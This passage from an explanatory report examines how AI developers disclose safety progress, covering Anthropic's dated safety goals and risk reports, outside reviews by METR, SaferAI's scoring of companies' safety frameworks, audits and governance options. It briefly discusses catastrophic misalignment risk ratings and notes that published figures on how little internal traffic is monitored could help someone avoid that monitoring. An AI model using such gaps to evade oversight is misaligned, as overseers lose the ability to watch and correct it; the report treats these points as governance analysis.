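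An average can also hide a serious decline in one area behind progress on easier work. If the example company patched its servers faster, its overall score might not change even as more of its agents' work moved to an untested model. A better summary is a list of the triggers reached. The example has seven, which a director can read in a minute.

### Anthropic's Roadmap as a progress report

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated safety goals. The company says in its policy that it will openly grade itself on these goals, but that they are "not hard commitments". It hopes that public deadlines will push departments to work together. In October 2026 the list had five goals, due between December 2026 and July 2027.

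| Goal | Target date | Outcome reported | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming that beats the bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 | The summary results, but not the attacks |
| First phase of the trial of isolated working | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | The new date and the reason given for it |
| Training and audits in line with Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | The Constitution and some published audits |
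| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July | The proposals themselves |
| Security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open | Almost nothing beyond the date and the areas covered |

Anthropic keeps an archive with the original wording of each former goal and, for most, how confident it was of success. This is good practice because readers can see what changed and, in time, whether the goals it was more confident about succeed more often.

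The archive also shows the limits of self-grading. Anthropic retired the goal on Claude's Constitution 18 days after its deadline, without grading it. The company said it had done much of the work but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. An independent grader might have called the goal partly met.

Anthropic had also changed the wording in July, which it described as a clarification. It originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If it deploys that model four months after changing the internal Constitution, the public could wait about seven months for the update instead of three.

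The security goal is the hardest to check. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list that it hasn't published, so outsiders know neither the number of items nor the share that would count as success. In October the company added goals to the list for platform security and the physical security of data centres. These additions are probably sensible, but adding or deleting items changes the share completed even if nobody does any work.

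To make later changes detectable without revealing the list, Anthropic could publish a cryptographic hash of the list combined with a long random number. The random number would prevent anyone from working out the contents by guessing. An auditor who later saw the list and the number could confirm that the list had not changed.

The company says it redacts the public Roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers. The full version is available to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. An outright lie would therefore be risky, but the company could easily grade itself generously without being challenged.

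### Risk reports and other public documents

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under its policy, each report must explain why the benefits justify the risks, describe notable changes in safeguards and acknowledge each redaction. The information can be up to 30 days old at publication. The Next Web notes that the report published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, so Anthropic used the full 30 days.

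The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and then share it with the board and the trust, usually for information only. The board and the trust have to approve it themselves only if the company's case depends heavily on comparison with the risks from other developers' models.

Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but that the company was less confident of this than before. It also raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and used the new rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Because Anthropic published a worse rating of itself, the report is probably not just advertising. But the new rating shows only that the assessed risk rose, and readers can't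 tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

Outside review can show whether the evidence supports a rating. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had supplied five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions. Someone with only the public report could not have found the miscounted answer unless Anthropic had published the raw survey data.

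thezvi was sceptical of the risk reports at first but now values them, because Anthropic reveals alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose. He adds that this holds only if the company isn't leaving out the worst ones.

OpenAI ties its reporting more to specific events. It publishes system cards for new models, wrote a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack and has set deadlines for disclosing simpler cases of misalignment. These documents can describe a single failure better than a periodic report, but readers have to work out the overall level of risk for themselves. A month without a report may also mean that nothing happened or that the company chose not to report an incident.

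Google DeepMind's framework contains fewer commitments that outsiders can hold the company to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company does better in assessments that also count model cards and safety research.

### Scores from outside

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria carry different weights within four dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the total. A criterion that a framework doesn't mention scores 0 per cent, one that it partly addresses scores 25, and a perfect treatment scores 100. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we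 may consider").

| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
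| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row shows that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. This is a good answer to companies that call stronger commitments unrealistic, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. The table also shows how averages can hide weaknesses, since xAI and NVIDIA get the same total although xAI scores far lower on treating risks.

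The scores measure companies' documents rather than their practice. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also earn points for a danger threshold that is too high to be useful. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it doesn't cover the Roadmap or the risk reports.

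California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. A public score that penalises vagueness is useful because it gives companies a reason to be specific, though probably a weaker one than the fines give them to be vague.

### Who could check the numbers

An internal audit team is the obvious first choice to check the board's table, because it reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because both models and attacks change quickly. Findings about access controls and logs last longer, and findings about who may approve a release last longest. An auditor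 could therefore recheck safeguard tests every quarter and decision rules once a year.

Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Some developers hold general security certificates such as ISO and SOC 2, but Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone checks governance as a whole or compliance with the safety frameworks.

Employees can also check what a company reports. Anthropic has promised in its policy to show the complete risk reports to at least 200 of its employees and to accept anonymous complaints. Employees can recognise a false statement about their own work more easily than an outsider, though they may hesitate to damage a company that pays them partly in shares.

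Outside reviewers have less to lose from an unfavorable finding, but the company often decides what they see. Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a report on a model that can automate AI research is too redacted for readers to judge its conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. A separate review, about once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

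Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually get. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support these evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence. An evaluator who depends on the company to renew a contract may be reluctant to embarrass it, even with deep access.

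Illinois will require audits from 2028. Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that covers outside auditors. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, sets out four options, drawing on seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

| Option | Who checks | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
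|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Government inspectors and testers | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Outside assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No common checker | Low | Low | Low |

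These ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement. Mitch and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how dangerous AI could become, and that a risk of catastrophe may justify government enforcement. Inspection can also disrupt a security team's priorities. George Tsantes of the advisory firm Newport tells CSO Online that a regulator's complaint can move the twentieth item on a team's list to the top. Regulators could reduce this problem by inspecting the evidence behind the company's most serious triggers before turning to their own checklists.

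### How much to publish

Disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes and helps other companies find their own. METR caught the miscounted survey answer, and Anthropic looked for its cyber incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. Customers and lawmakers also have little reason to believe a figure that nobody outside the company can examine.

But publishing details can help attackers. Anthropic's August figures on how little of some internal traffic it analysed were useful to anyone judging its monitoring, but they could also help an employee avoid it. A list of unfixed weaknesses that could give access to the model weights would be even more useful to a thief. Companies can also cite security to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell when they are doing so. Anthropic's policy sensibly asks external reviewers to judge whether redactions are justified.

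A company could also give different readers different amounts of detail, as in this illustrative arrangement.

| Information | Board, auditors and regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Gate decisions | Every decision, with its evidence and dates | Quarterly counts, including exceptions and misses |
| Exit margin | The exact figure and the tests behind it | Whether it is above 10 |
| Weak routes to the weights | The full list | The number closed and how long each was open |
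| Monitoring | The share analysed for each kind of traffic | An auditor's opinion on whether it is enough |
| Serious incidents | The full record | A short notice by a fixed date, with details after the fix |

Auditors and regulators can leak secrets too. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve, or having them work in a closed environment. Regulators need similar precautions, because an agency that stored every developer's list of weak routes would become a target. Inspectors could instead read the list at the company's offices without taking a copy.
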